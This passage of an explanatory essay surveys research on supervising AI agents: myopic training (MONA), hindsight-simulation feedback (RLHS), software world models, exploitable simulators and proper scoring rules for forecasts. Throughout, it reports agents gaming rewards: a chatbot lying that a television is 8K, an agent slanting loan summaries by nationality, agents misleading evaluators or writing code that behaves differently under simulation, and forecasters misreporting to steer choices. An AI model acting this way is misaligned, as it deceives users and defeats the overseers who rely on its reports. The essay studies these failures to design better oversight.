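In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had great difficulty producing the move, because no human evaluator would have approved it beforehand. A critic of myopic training estimated that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the advantage of each move in order to reward it.

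But Go is an unusually favourable case for ordinary training. The rules settle who won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In the shop, a strange plan that lowers the reported failures may be good, or it may have corrupted the report. MONA avoids plans that only look good in the figures, but it also loses the brilliant moves. The example of plans A and B suggests that this trade is worthwhile only if corrupted reports are common or very harmful.

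The essay on process-based supervision argues that this approach gives up far too much. Besides the bolts, it discusses steps an agent takes to find something out. Suppose an agent working on a laser sensor proposes to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure about a legal limit. The evaluator can't see whether the agent is unsure, only whether they would be unsure themselves, and the agent may have learned the answer earlier in the project or may be confused about something else. So training rewards purchases that look informative to the evaluator, which are not always the ones that would teach the agent something. The essay argues that an AI trained this way probably couldn't get much of significance done.

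Christiano responded to the general worry by proposing amplified evaluators, which are meant to stay stronger than the agent, so that the agent can surpass people without surpassing its evaluator. It is also easier to judge a plan than to invent one, and small misjudgements need not ruin a project. In a discussion of the paper, one of MONA's authors gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the evaluator carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the next approved step is to go back, so the agent is only slightly inefficient. The author also recommended showing the evaluator the immediate result of each click in such tasks. But a wrong click is noticed quickly and wastes only a few seconds, while a slow project can go wrong even though every email looks sensible.

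Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, whose cheating people can usually detect and correct, but they want it ready for systems whose cheating nobody can detect. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since both leave behind the cases that resist. One commenter thought that invisible long-term cheating was unlikely in the systems that matter most soon, and would put the effort into other precautions. Someone replied with a hypothetical example in which a coding agent learns to leave out error checks because this makes programs faster. Faults appear months later, and everybody puts them down to the difficulty of anticipating everything. Only a comparison with an agent trained differently would reveal the cause. Evaluators have similar trouble tracing a late failure back to the step that caused it.

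### Winning the evaluator over

The control theorem allows a MONA agent to influence its approval at the current step, and the essay predicts that it will. At first the agent will explain its proposals clearly, since clear explanations get better scores. Training will then reward more elaborate explanations, then subtly misleading ones, and finally false ones wherever the evaluator can't check. The essay argues that this is still much less dangerous than an agent learning to gather money or influence in the real world, because the MONA agent has only practised getting a good mark for one proposal.

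The critic of myopic training thought that the danger went further. Any set of approvals $M(s,a)$ has an equivalent in ordinary training. If the developers set the reward to

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the situation after the action, then an ordinary agent that adds up its rewards will prefer the same actions as a short-sighted agent trained directly on $M$. So short-sighted training can't be what makes the behaviour good. If the approvals encourage a harmful long-term plan, the agent will learn the plan.

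An evaluator with enough foresight to train a capable agent may be vulnerable to its plans. One critic imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with a message hidden in the whole that would sway the reader. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book. If they predict it in detail, they read the message in their own prediction and may be swayed by it. If they can't predict it in detail, they can't tell which first paragraphs lead to good novels.

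A defender of judging actions by approval accepted the equation but not the conclusion, arguing that people make less dangerous mistakes when they approve actions than when they write down a reward for results. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to steer in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Nobody watching would have approved another circle. People also often judge actions by habit and rules of thumb, so the evaluator doesn't always have to imagine the full result.

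The critic granted that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with the reward itself. In that case, an ordinary agent has a reason to seek out situations where the reward is inflated, while a short-sighted agent interferes only when doing so raises its immediate reward. The camera game tests roughly this case, and MONA has a clear advantage there.

### Plans that training didn't ask for

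MONA removes a reason to plan a long deception, but the agent might acquire one elsewhere. Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. For example, models trained only to predict the next word can still behave in far-sighted ways. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a character of its own, it might pursue schemes that its rewards never encouraged.

They also cannot prove that a short horizon always rules out long schemes. An agent may take the first step of one because that step looks good for other reasons, and then be able to complete the rest. Results also don't consistently improve or worsen as the horizon grows. They give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, the best possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. They think an agent is very unlikely to stumble on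 a successful long deception in the real world, where such schemes are hard to find even on purpose.

The essay describes a less accidental way for training to produce an agent that cares about real future results. To predict what an evaluator will approve, an agent has to know what the evaluator expects to happen, and careful evaluators are often right. An agent that cares about real results will therefore do well in its reviews, and training may strengthen that concern even though no reward depends on what happens later. Nobody will notice the concern as long as the results the agent wants match the results the evaluator expects. The two may differ in a situation unlike any in training, and if the agent is capable enough to achieve its own aims on the first attempt, a low score afterwards would come too late to stop it.

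## Showing the evaluator a predicted result

An evaluator who scores an action by its expected results has to predict those results and judge how good they would be. People are often better at judging than at predicting. The reviewer of the payment change didn't know how the bank behaves at the end of the month, but would have known at once that charging customers twice is bad. So developers could have something else make the prediction and ask the evaluator only to judge the predicted result.

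A *world model* predicts what will happen after a given action in a given situation. It can be a hand-written program, like the simulated produce wholesaler, or a language model that has learned from records of past events. A *simulated outcome* is the world model's predicted result, which the developers show to the evaluator in place of the real one.

Suppose a world model has learned from the bank's documentation and predicts a 90% chance of double charges under the short retry rule. The developers simulate 20 months with that rule, and some customers pay twice in 18 of them. The reviewer gives each of those 18 months a score of 3 and each of the other two a score of 9, for an average of 3.6. The careful version scores 8 every time. The comparison takes an afternoon, and the reviewer prefers the careful version without ever having thought about slow banks.

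### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, applied this idea to chatbots that give advice. It addresses a slightly different problem from Lang and colleagues' theorem, where the evaluator can't see what the agent did. In RLHS, the evaluator sees the whole conversation but has to guess its consequences, and the agent's own words influence the guess.

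Let $s$ be the true situation when the conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind at that point. $EU(s, z)$ is how well things will go for the user on average from there. The *foresight value* of the conversation is

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the user's belief about the situation. The *hindsight value* is

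$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

where $P_W$ is the world model's belief. (Despite the name, nobody has seen a real result yet.) The two formulas differ only in where the belief about the situation comes from. The user's belief depends on $z$, which the agent has just spent a conversation shaping. Developers can keep the world model's belief separate by leaving the conversation out of the text it reads.

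Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the three in the shop is 8K. A correct purchase is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot admits that none of them will do, the customer leaves and the conversation is worth 0. If it claims that one of them is 8K and the customer is 95% convinced, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A more persuasive message that convinced the customer completely would raise it to 1. The world model doesn't take the message as input and gives that television a 10% chance of being 8K, so the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 however persuasive the message is. Training therefore rewards the honest answer over the lie only if it uses the hindsight value.

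The message still affects the hindsight value in one legitimate way, by influencing what the customer buys. But once the customer has bought a particular television, the message can't change the world model's prediction of how that purchase will turn out.

### Advice on shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three invented settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online course advice. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The customer had to ask the chatbot about the features, which it could see in a table that sometimes left one unspecified. A purchase that met the customer's need scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

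A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the training feedback in place of people. It played the customer, chose an option, and then picked which of two conversations it preferred. Ordinary RLHF collected this judgement straight after the choice, while RLHS first showed the model the simulated result. In the main version of RLHS, *partial hindsight*, the model was shown only the result of its own choice. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons per setting and trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

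The results for the shopping chatbot built on Llama-2-7B, with the evaluator's rating rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

| Feedback used in training | Evaluator's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the ratings rose during training while the customers' real outcomes got worse, which is a form of deceptive inflation. The last row is the most relevant to the foresight gap, because a model no stronger than the agent still removed most of the damage. This suggests that a world model doesn't have to be much better than the agent to be useful. However, the prediction was easy, because the world model only had to work out whether an item met a stated need, in a shop where every feature was either listed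 or marked as unknown.

What the models learned also carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping, then tested them for invented facts. Average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after RLHF and 50% after RLHS.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished shopping chatbots on 200 people, with 20 in each of ten scenarios. Half of each group used the RLHF chatbot and half used the RLHS one. Participants received a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the item or return it, which gave the regret rate.

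| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who used the RLHF chatbot were on average worse off than if they had bought nothing, and nearly two-thirds of those who bought something regretted it. An evaluator who looked only at the first row would have judged the chatbots equal.

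The differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the later rating came only a few minutes after the first, in a session of about five minutes, and the participants had spent no money of their own. The chatbots' replies were written in advance. The buyers learned the true answer rather than a simulated one, so the study shows that RLHS produced a better chatbot but not how people judge when shown a simulated future. The closest evidence on that is a separate study in which 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. The AI evaluator agreed with the majority in all ten and chose the same purchases as people did 95% of the time.

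The researchers also point out a gap in the method. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, option B had them and cost $770, and the record for option C had no information about its racks. The RLHS chatbot told the customer that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, which did have adjustable racks. The customer's utility was 770/950, or 0.81, because B would have met the requirement for $180 less. Partial hindsight doesn't show the evaluator that B also had adjustable racks, so the evaluator can't penalize the chatbot for the overpayment. The loss goes untraced, like a lost sale. The developers could also have simulated buying B, but they would have to do this for every alternative that matters.

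### What a code change will break

The effects of an action are harder for a world model to predict in a software company than in a shop. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which other parts of a system a code change will break. A *consumer* is a service, library or database that depends on the changed code, and the change's *blast set* is the set of parts it breaks. Every change in the study passed the tests of the project that the agent was editing. For example, if the shop's accounting program reads the payment records directly, renaming a column could pass every payment test and still break the accounting program.

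Engineers' standard way to look for such damage is to run a program that extracts a graph of recorded dependencies, then treat everything connected to the changed code as at risk. This method flags some services that tolerate the change and misses couplings that are absent from the graph. Su and colleagues built simulated systems in which the extraction program misses couplings at rates meant to match real failures, for example 60% of the cases where one service reads another's database directly.

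The researchers collected training data by restoring a system to the same saved state several times and making a different change each time. Because everything else was held fixed, they could see what each change did. A company can do the same with copies of its software, but it can't return its customers to an earlier state.

On new simulated systems, the trained model predicted the blast set with an F1 score of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for the dependency graph. The graph did better where it recorded the coupling, and the model did better where a coupling was missing. The model's F1 in those missing cases was still poor, at 0.304 against 0.189 for the graph. On real software libraries, the same comparison gave 0.198 against 0.137.

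Some of the remaining error is unavoidable for any model that sees only the graph and the change. Suppose two services call the same payment function, and the change renames one field in its reply. One service uses the field and breaks, and the other ignores it. If the graph records both calls in the same way, the model has to give both services the same probability. When a fraction $p$ of such services break, the best prediction is $p$ itself, and its average squared error is

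$$p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ that floor is 0.25, and more training on the same inputs will not lower it. Missing couplings raise it further. In the test systems, 34.8% of broken consumers were connected to the change only through couplings that the graph lacked, so a method that follows the graph could find at most about 65% of them. Lowering the floor requires new information, such as the results of running some of the affected services.

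### When to act on a predicted break

Su and colleagues also worked out what to do with an uncertain prediction. Before a change goes live, the agent can protect a service by updating it to work with the new code. If protecting a service costs $c_{\text{protect}}$ and a break costs $c_{\text{break}}$, the agent should protect it when its break probability $\beta$ satisfies

$$\beta > \frac{c_{\text{protect}}}{c_{\text{break}}}$$

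Their tests deducted 0.05 points for protecting a service and 0.25 for a break, so the threshold was 0.2. They sampled the model's prediction 64 times and estimated $\beta$ for each service as the fraction of samples that included it in the blast set. If the accounting program appears 16 times, $\beta$ is 0.25. Leaving it unprotected would lose 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 points on average, which is more than 0.05, so the agent should protect it. If it appears 8 times, the average loss is about 0.031, so the agent should leave it unprotected. The dependency graph is a poor guide on its own because it marks each service as either broken or safe, which gives the agent no probability to compare with the threshold. The agent therefore protects every service marked broken and no others.

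The agent can also accept a penalty to run a service and find out whether it breaks. If the penalty is 0.01, checking makes sense for any service with a break probability between 5% and 80%. Below 5% the service is probably fine, and above 80% the agent may as well protect it without checking.

These are the average scores on 40 planning tasks, after all costs:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Protect everything the dependency graph marks | 0.685 |
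| Protect by predicted break probability | 0.757 |
| Check every service, at 0.02 per check | 0.780 |
| Run the whole system before every change, at 0.05 per run | 0.823 |
| Run the whole system only when the predictions justify it | 0.823 |
| Check every service, at 0.01 per check | 0.826 |

Prediction worked better than the graph, and real checks worked better than prediction wherever they were cheap. The world model seems most useful in the two rows at 0.823, where using its predictions to decide when a full run was worthwhile cut spending on runs from 0.05 to 0.01 per task without lowering the final score. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore use a world model mainly to choose which changes to actually run.

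Training on the consequences of past changes also improved the agents themselves. On real libraries, a small coding agent named 27.6% of the affected consumers before training and 49.9% after, and the average number of services it broke per task fell from 0.387 to 0.309. In a side comparison, a simple statistical model predicted blast sets better than the language model did, so the language model may not be the important part.

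### What a world model hasn't seen

Predicted results help with ordinary actions too. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested household tasks in a text game, such as finding a plate, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. The agent proposed four actions at each step. A world model predicted what the agent would see after each one, and a second model, the *critic*, estimated the chance of finishing the task from there. The agent succeeded 56.9% of the time when it took the action it had proposed most often, 66.4% when it chose by predicted results, and 70.4% when it chose by real results. In full training, success rose from 63.5% to 87.5% with about the same amount of real experience.

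The world model predicted the next observation exactly 99.7% of the time when it followed from things the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when it revealed a new object, such as the contents of an unopened cabinet. A world model that has only seen ordinary days would have the same trouble predicting that a bank replies slowly at the end of the month. Gao and colleagues dealt with unreliable comparisons by checking some of them against real outcomes during training and giving more weight to the kinds that had proved right. A developer can do this when outcomes arrive within the episode, but delayed consequences arrive too late.

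Seeing a simulation doesn't always improve an evaluator's judgement. *Augur* (2026) describes a tool that simulates how invented people would react over time to a change in a product or policy. Its developers had four AI models judge 50 decisions with and without the simulation. They decided beforehand to count the simulation as helpful if it raised accuracy by at least 6 percentage points and corrected more judgements than it made wrong for most of the models. The simulation did not meet this standard. It helped most on decisions where the title alone gave the model little information, and added nothing where the answer was already clear. That pattern is plausible, but the developers saw it only after the main test had come out negative.

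A world model can do worse than add nothing. If it is wrong in the right places, training against it can teach the agent to prefer a bad action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this precisely. Let $J_{\text{real}}$ be the value of a policy in the real world and $J_{\text{model}}$ its value in the world model. The world model is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

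$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

The two versions of the payment change are such a pair. The careful version is worth 8 and the short one 3.6. In a simulation where the bank either answers at once or never answers, as in the agent's test program, the short version is worth 9 and the careful one is still worth 8. Anyone who uses that simulation to train or to choose will therefore get the short version, which is the wrong one.

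The paper proves that when an agent has a wide range of policies to choose from, the world model will put some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it values all policies equally or ranks every pair correctly. The same is true of imperfect rewards. With a short, fixed list of policies, developers can always find an imperfect reward that reverses no pair, but the paper shows that there is no such guarantee for world models. The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversals are or how soon an agent would find them, and many may be trivial. But training moves the agent towards whatever the model overrates, so it is likely to find the large ones.

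RLHS is also vulnerable to this. As Liang and colleagues argue, the agent has no reason to distort the world model's mistakes, since its messages can't affect them, but it still has a reason to exploit them. If the world model wrongly gives one of the televisions a 70% chance of being 8K, steering the customer to that television has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 0 for admitting that none will do.

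### A simulation that brought the cheating back

In the same year as RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues also tried simulated outcomes and reported that cheating returned. They were testing MONA, which rewards each step according to the evaluator's approval of it, with approval that came from a simulation. In their loan task, an agent summarises an application without giving the applicant's nationality and then decides from the summary. For this test, a fixed copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary, and the agent's reward for the summary depended on whether that decision was correct.

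The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries by nationality, as it had under ordinary training, and the fixed copy accepted or rejected the applicants accordingly. As before, switching the nationalities changed the decisions. Nobody had trained the copy to respond to slanted summaries, but it responded to their tone.

Farquhar and colleagues took this as a further reason to keep outcomes out of the approval. They rank ways of producing approval by expected safety and put simulated results near the bottom. If the evaluator finishes the task in the simulation, the agent can't gain from cheats that the evaluator would never carry out, but it can try to nudge the evaluator into unknowingly completing one. If the agent finishes the task itself in a perfect simulation, the incentives are the same as in ordinary training. An imperfect simulation has one advantage, since the agent can't learn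 to exploit parts of the real world that the simulation leaves out.

They also replied directly to Liang and colleagues, classing the flattery that RLHS targets as single-step reward hacking. For very capable future systems, they think that relying on the evaluator's own foresight and addressing single-step reward hacking in other ways would be safer than showing the evaluator results. The RLHS paper contains no reply to this.

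### Why the two experiments disagree

The two results don't contradict each other, because the simulations had different things in them.

| | Liang and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's output | Advice to a customer | Summary of a loan application |
| Who acts in the simulation | The customer | A fixed copy of the agent's model |
| Where the output goes | To the customer, but not to the world model | To the model whose decision is the simulated result |
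| Steps the cheat needs | One | Two |

In the shop, the person who acts on the advice is also the person it is supposed to help. A misled customer makes a bad purchase, sees the result and gives a low score. In the loan task, the fixed copy takes the agent's place in a later step of the agent's own work. The agent can cheat in two steps, by writing a slanted summary and then making a decision that responds to the slant. Having a fixed copy make the decision was supposed to prevent this, but the copy responded to the slant anyway.

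The agent's output also plays a different part in the two setups. In RLHS, the simulated customer sees the agent's advice, but the advice can't affect the prediction of whether the television is 8K. In the loan test, the fixed copy's prediction was itself the decision, and the copy had only the agent's summary to base it on.

The tasks also differed in what their scores rewarded, which may matter more than the other differences. The score in the shop measured roughly what the designers wanted, a suitable television at a good price. The score in the loan task rewarded decisions that used nationality, because the researchers had built the data that way to tempt the agent. A simulated result can expose advice that leads to a bad outcome, but not behaviour that leads to an outcome the score wrongly counts as good. An evaluator shown that the Welsh applicant had correctly received a loan would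 have seen no problem. Neither paper varied this difference on its own, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement it explains. More than a year later, Heath still listed the effect of tying approval to outcomes as an open question, and tested approval from learned predictors and deliberately flawed ones but not from simulated outcomes.

The developers could have caught the slanted summaries by using the simulation differently. They could have run each application twice, changing only the nationality, and penalised any summary that led to different decisions. This comparison is easy in a simulation and close to impossible with real applicants, but somebody must first suspect that nationality affects the summaries.

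The payment change resembles the shop because the agent finishes once the new rule is live, so the simulated month contains only customers and a bank. I expect simulated results to help here for the same reasons as in the shop. If the agent instead kept running the website during that month, the payment change would resemble the loan task, because the agent could make its first week look better by hiding the refund form in the simulated second week.

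RLHS also relies on keeping the prediction separate from what the agent writes, which is harder with code. A world model can predict how a television will turn out without reading the chatbot's message, but it can't predict what a program will do without reading the program or a description of it. Su and colleagues' model reads a plain-language description of each change. If the agent writes that description, it can influence the prediction much as the chatbot influenced the customer. A reassuring comment in the code might do the same. Developers could have somebody else write the description, or run the code against a simulated bank and judge only its behaviour, but an agent could write code that recognises the simulated bank and behaves differently there.

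### Longer plans and better forecasters

These experiments are all short. A shopping conversation ends in one purchase, the loan task has two steps, and Su and colleagues' model predicts one change at a time and then needs the actual result. Liang and colleagues say that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for processes with many stages.

Their theory gives an idea of what a longer simulation would need. If it stops after $N$ steps, and the rewards of any two steps differ by at most $\Delta$, the effects it leaves out can shift a comparison by up to

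$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a simulation that stops after 30 days leaves out up to 73% of the largest possible difference between two futures. One that stops after a year leaves out up to 2.5%. This favours long simulations, but only if the simulated days are accurate. If a simulated business has a 2% chance each day of departing from what the real one would do, 55% of the simulations are still accurate after 30 days, and only 16% after 90. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" from this kind of trade-off. Within that horizon, an imperfect model is sure to meet a looser standard that tolerates some error. Nobody has measured the safe horizon for a language model that simulates a company.

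The other untested case is an agent that predicts better than the world model. In RLHS the world model was either about ten times the size of the chatbot or the chatbot's own base model, and in the loan task the fixed copy was the same model as the agent. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems do, because better world models will give evaluators better predictions. But agents will improve too, so the method will depend on how well the world model predicts compared with the agent.

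Suppose the world model lacks the bank's documentation and gives double charges a 5% chance, as the reviewer did. A double charge then occurs in one of the 20 simulated months, and the average score for the short version is (19 × 9 + 3)/20 = 8.7. The reviewer would have given the same score without the simulation, but will probably feel surer of it after watching 19 good months. The agent has read the documentation and could supply the missing fact, but then it could also influence the world model's predictions.

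## How to trust a forecast that cannot yet be checked

An evaluator who can't see an effect depends on somebody's forecast of it, whether that is a number or a simulated month. People usually trust a forecaster who has a good record on questions that have since been settled. That record is weaker evidence of accuracy on results years away, and it can mislead if the forecasts determined which results anybody saw.

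### Scores that reward honesty

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, define a *proper scoring rule* as one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score. Strictness matters because paying an expert $5 for any forecast is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

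The best-known strictly proper rule is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, the loss is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. When the true chance is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

If the true chance of harm is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.1 has 0.25. Even the best forecaster can't avoid the 0.21, because the event is uncertain. The other 0.04 comes from forecasting the wrong probability.

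Many natural scoring rules do not make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the evaluator penalizes forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. If the true chance of harm is 0.3, a forecast of $p$ has an expected penalty of $0.3(1-p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is lowest at $p = 0$. Forecasters would call harm impossible whenever it was less likely than not, and the evaluator would never hear about a 30% risk.

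A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but an honest forecaster can still be ignorant. If the true chance of double charges is 90%, a reviewer who sincerely puts it at 5% has an expected loss of 0.81, while a forecaster who has read the bank's documentation and says 90% has an expected loss of 0.09. The scores clearly distinguish the two, but only after the month is over.

### Training on settled questions

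Developers can use such scores to train forecasters as well as to rank them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on questions about the news. They took articles published up to some date, generated a yes-or-no question about what would happen afterwards, and gave the model only material from before that date. A second model, kept fixed during training, determined the outcome from later articles.

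The reward was the *logarithmic score*, another strictly proper rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. Giving 50% to something that happens scores −0.69, and giving it 1% scores −4.6. The model made four attempts at each question, and training reinforced the reasoning behind the attempts that scored above the average of the four.

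The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. All the test questions had later dates. Turtel and colleagues generated 500 of them in the same way as the training questions, and people wrote the other 293 for Metaculus.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
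|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Median of seven untrained attempts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

Forecasting 50% every time earns a Brier score of 0.25, so the untrained model was hardly better than chance. After training, it beat a model with seven times as many parameters. Training also cut its *calibration error*, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, by at least half on both tests. In a well-calibrated model, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Forecasting systems have since caught up with professionals on short-term questions, so the improvement matters more here than the model's final performance.

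This method has the main advantage of hindsight evaluation, since the outcome decides the score. It also avoids the main danger, that a forecast could influence the result used to score it, because the events had already happened when the model made its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues list as limits that every question had a yes-or-no answer, that the automatic pipeline may have introduced biases, and that they did not test training on live forecasts. They also threw out questions that the second model couldn't settle with confidence, and questions about the effects of an AI system's plan may well be of that kind.

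### From weeks to years

The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* covered events days to several weeks away, and Turtel and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for each time horizon. The results therefore don't show whether skill learned on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

There is some reason for hope. The trained model improved on questions that other people had written, and the habit of not overstating one's confidence should be useful at any distance. But short questions can fail to teach things that matter a great deal later. Suppose the bank has a 2% chance each month of changing its rules in a way that breaks the shop's payments. On one-month questions, a forecaster who correctly says 2% has an expected Brier loss of 0.0196, and one who always says 0 has 0.0200. Over five years the chance of a change is about 70%. The forecaster who compounds the monthly risk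 has an expected loss of 0.21, and the one who always says 0 has 0.70. Thousands of one-month questions would barely distinguish them. (The logarithmic score would do better, because it punishes certainty more.)

Training a model directly on five-year questions is hard in practice. Turtel and colleagues used only events that took place after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model might remember the answers. A model whose data ended six months ago can therefore practise on questions up to about six months long. Five-year questions would require a model built from text that stopped five years ago. Its forecasts would also cover just one five-year stretch of history, and a single recession or war could decide hundreds of the answers.

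### When the forecast makes the decision

Judging an agent's action adds a difficulty that news questions don't have. The evaluator needs a forecast for each option but sees only the result of the one they pick, so the forecasts for the other options can't be checked.

Suppose an agent proposes two plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. A forecasting system has accurate estimates of both probabilities. The evaluator picks the plan with the higher forecast, and the forecaster is scored by its Brier loss on that plan's outcome. If the forecaster reports its estimates, the evaluator picks plan A, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, the evaluator picks plan B, and the expected loss is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Misreporting improves the forecaster's expected score but cuts the chance of success from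 60% to 10%.

If a forecaster lied to talk evaluators out of a plan, the lie would not show up in its record, because nobody tries the plans it talks down. Among the plans that are tried, those it gave a 10% chance succeed 10% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. The forecaster needn't intend to mislead anyone. If developers train it on the results of decisions it influenced, forecasts that steer evaluators towards predictable outcomes will score well, and training will make them more common. Those outcomes may be bad, because a near-certain failure is as easy to forecast as a near-certain success.

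Economists met this problem in *decision markets*, where people bet on the result of each option and an organisation follows the bets. Robin Hanson, who proposed them in 1999, suggested cancelling the bets on options that the organisation didn't take. Chen and colleagues show how this fails. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. Experts earn money for improving the market's forecast. If this expert tells the truth, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the market's forecast for wind didn't change. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, the bet on wind is cancelled, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

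### Sometimes choosing at random

The standard remedy is to give every option some chance of being taken. Let $\phi_j$ be the probability that the evaluator takes option $j$, and $s_j$ the expected score of the forecast for it under an ordinary proper rule. The evaluator divides the score by $\phi_j$, so the forecaster's overall expected score is

$$\sum_j \phi_j \cdot \frac{s_j}{\phi_j} = \sum_j s_j$$

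Because the probabilities cancel, the forecaster gets the same score on average as if the evaluator had tried every option and scored each forecast, and so gains nothing by influencing the choice. Wang and Pfeiffer note that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero.

The table shows the two forecasters' expected losses if the evaluator takes the higher-rated plan nine times in ten and the other plan once.

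| Forecasts | Higher-rated plan always taken | Taken 90% of the time | Taken 90% of the time, losses divided by $\phi_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 0.60, B 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.225 | 0.33 |
| False: A 0.05, B 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.63 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the false forecasts still do better in the third column. They do worse only when the rare test of plan A counts ten times as much.

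For two versions of a web page, this does little harm. It lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, and the shop may want to assign customers at random anyway to measure the effect. The harm would be much greater if plan B could wipe out the customer database. Chen and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every option unless the decision maker sometimes takes each of them. An evaluator who wants to strictly reward honest forecasts about a disastrous plan would therefore have to carry it out occasionally.

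Taking the lower-rated plan less often doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator takes it once in 10,000 decisions, a forecaster has a 90% chance of going through 1,000 decisions without such a test. Each test then counts 10,000 times over, but a forecaster that learns by trial and error would still get almost no signal. Very large penalties for rarely caught shortcuts have the same weakness.

Evaluators can also ask for forecasts of an observable stand-in for the consequences, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes. The score then no longer depends on which option the evaluator takes. In the payment case, the reviewer could ask how long the bank will take to reply on the last day of the month. The shop can measure that whichever code it runs, and a slow reply implies double charges under the short rule. But someone has to know to ask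 about the reply time.

The evaluator could also reward the forecaster for the chosen plan's success, for example by giving it 1 point if the plan succeeds, minus its Brier loss. An honest forecast for a plan with success chance $q$ then earns $q - q(1-q) = q^2$ on average. This is 0.36 for plan A ($q = 0.6$) and 0.01 for plan B ($q = 0.1$), so the forecaster scores higher when the evaluator chooses the better plan and when the forecast for that plan is accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that scoring rules with both properties exist in a more general setting. These rules don't reward accuracy about plans the evaluator rejects.

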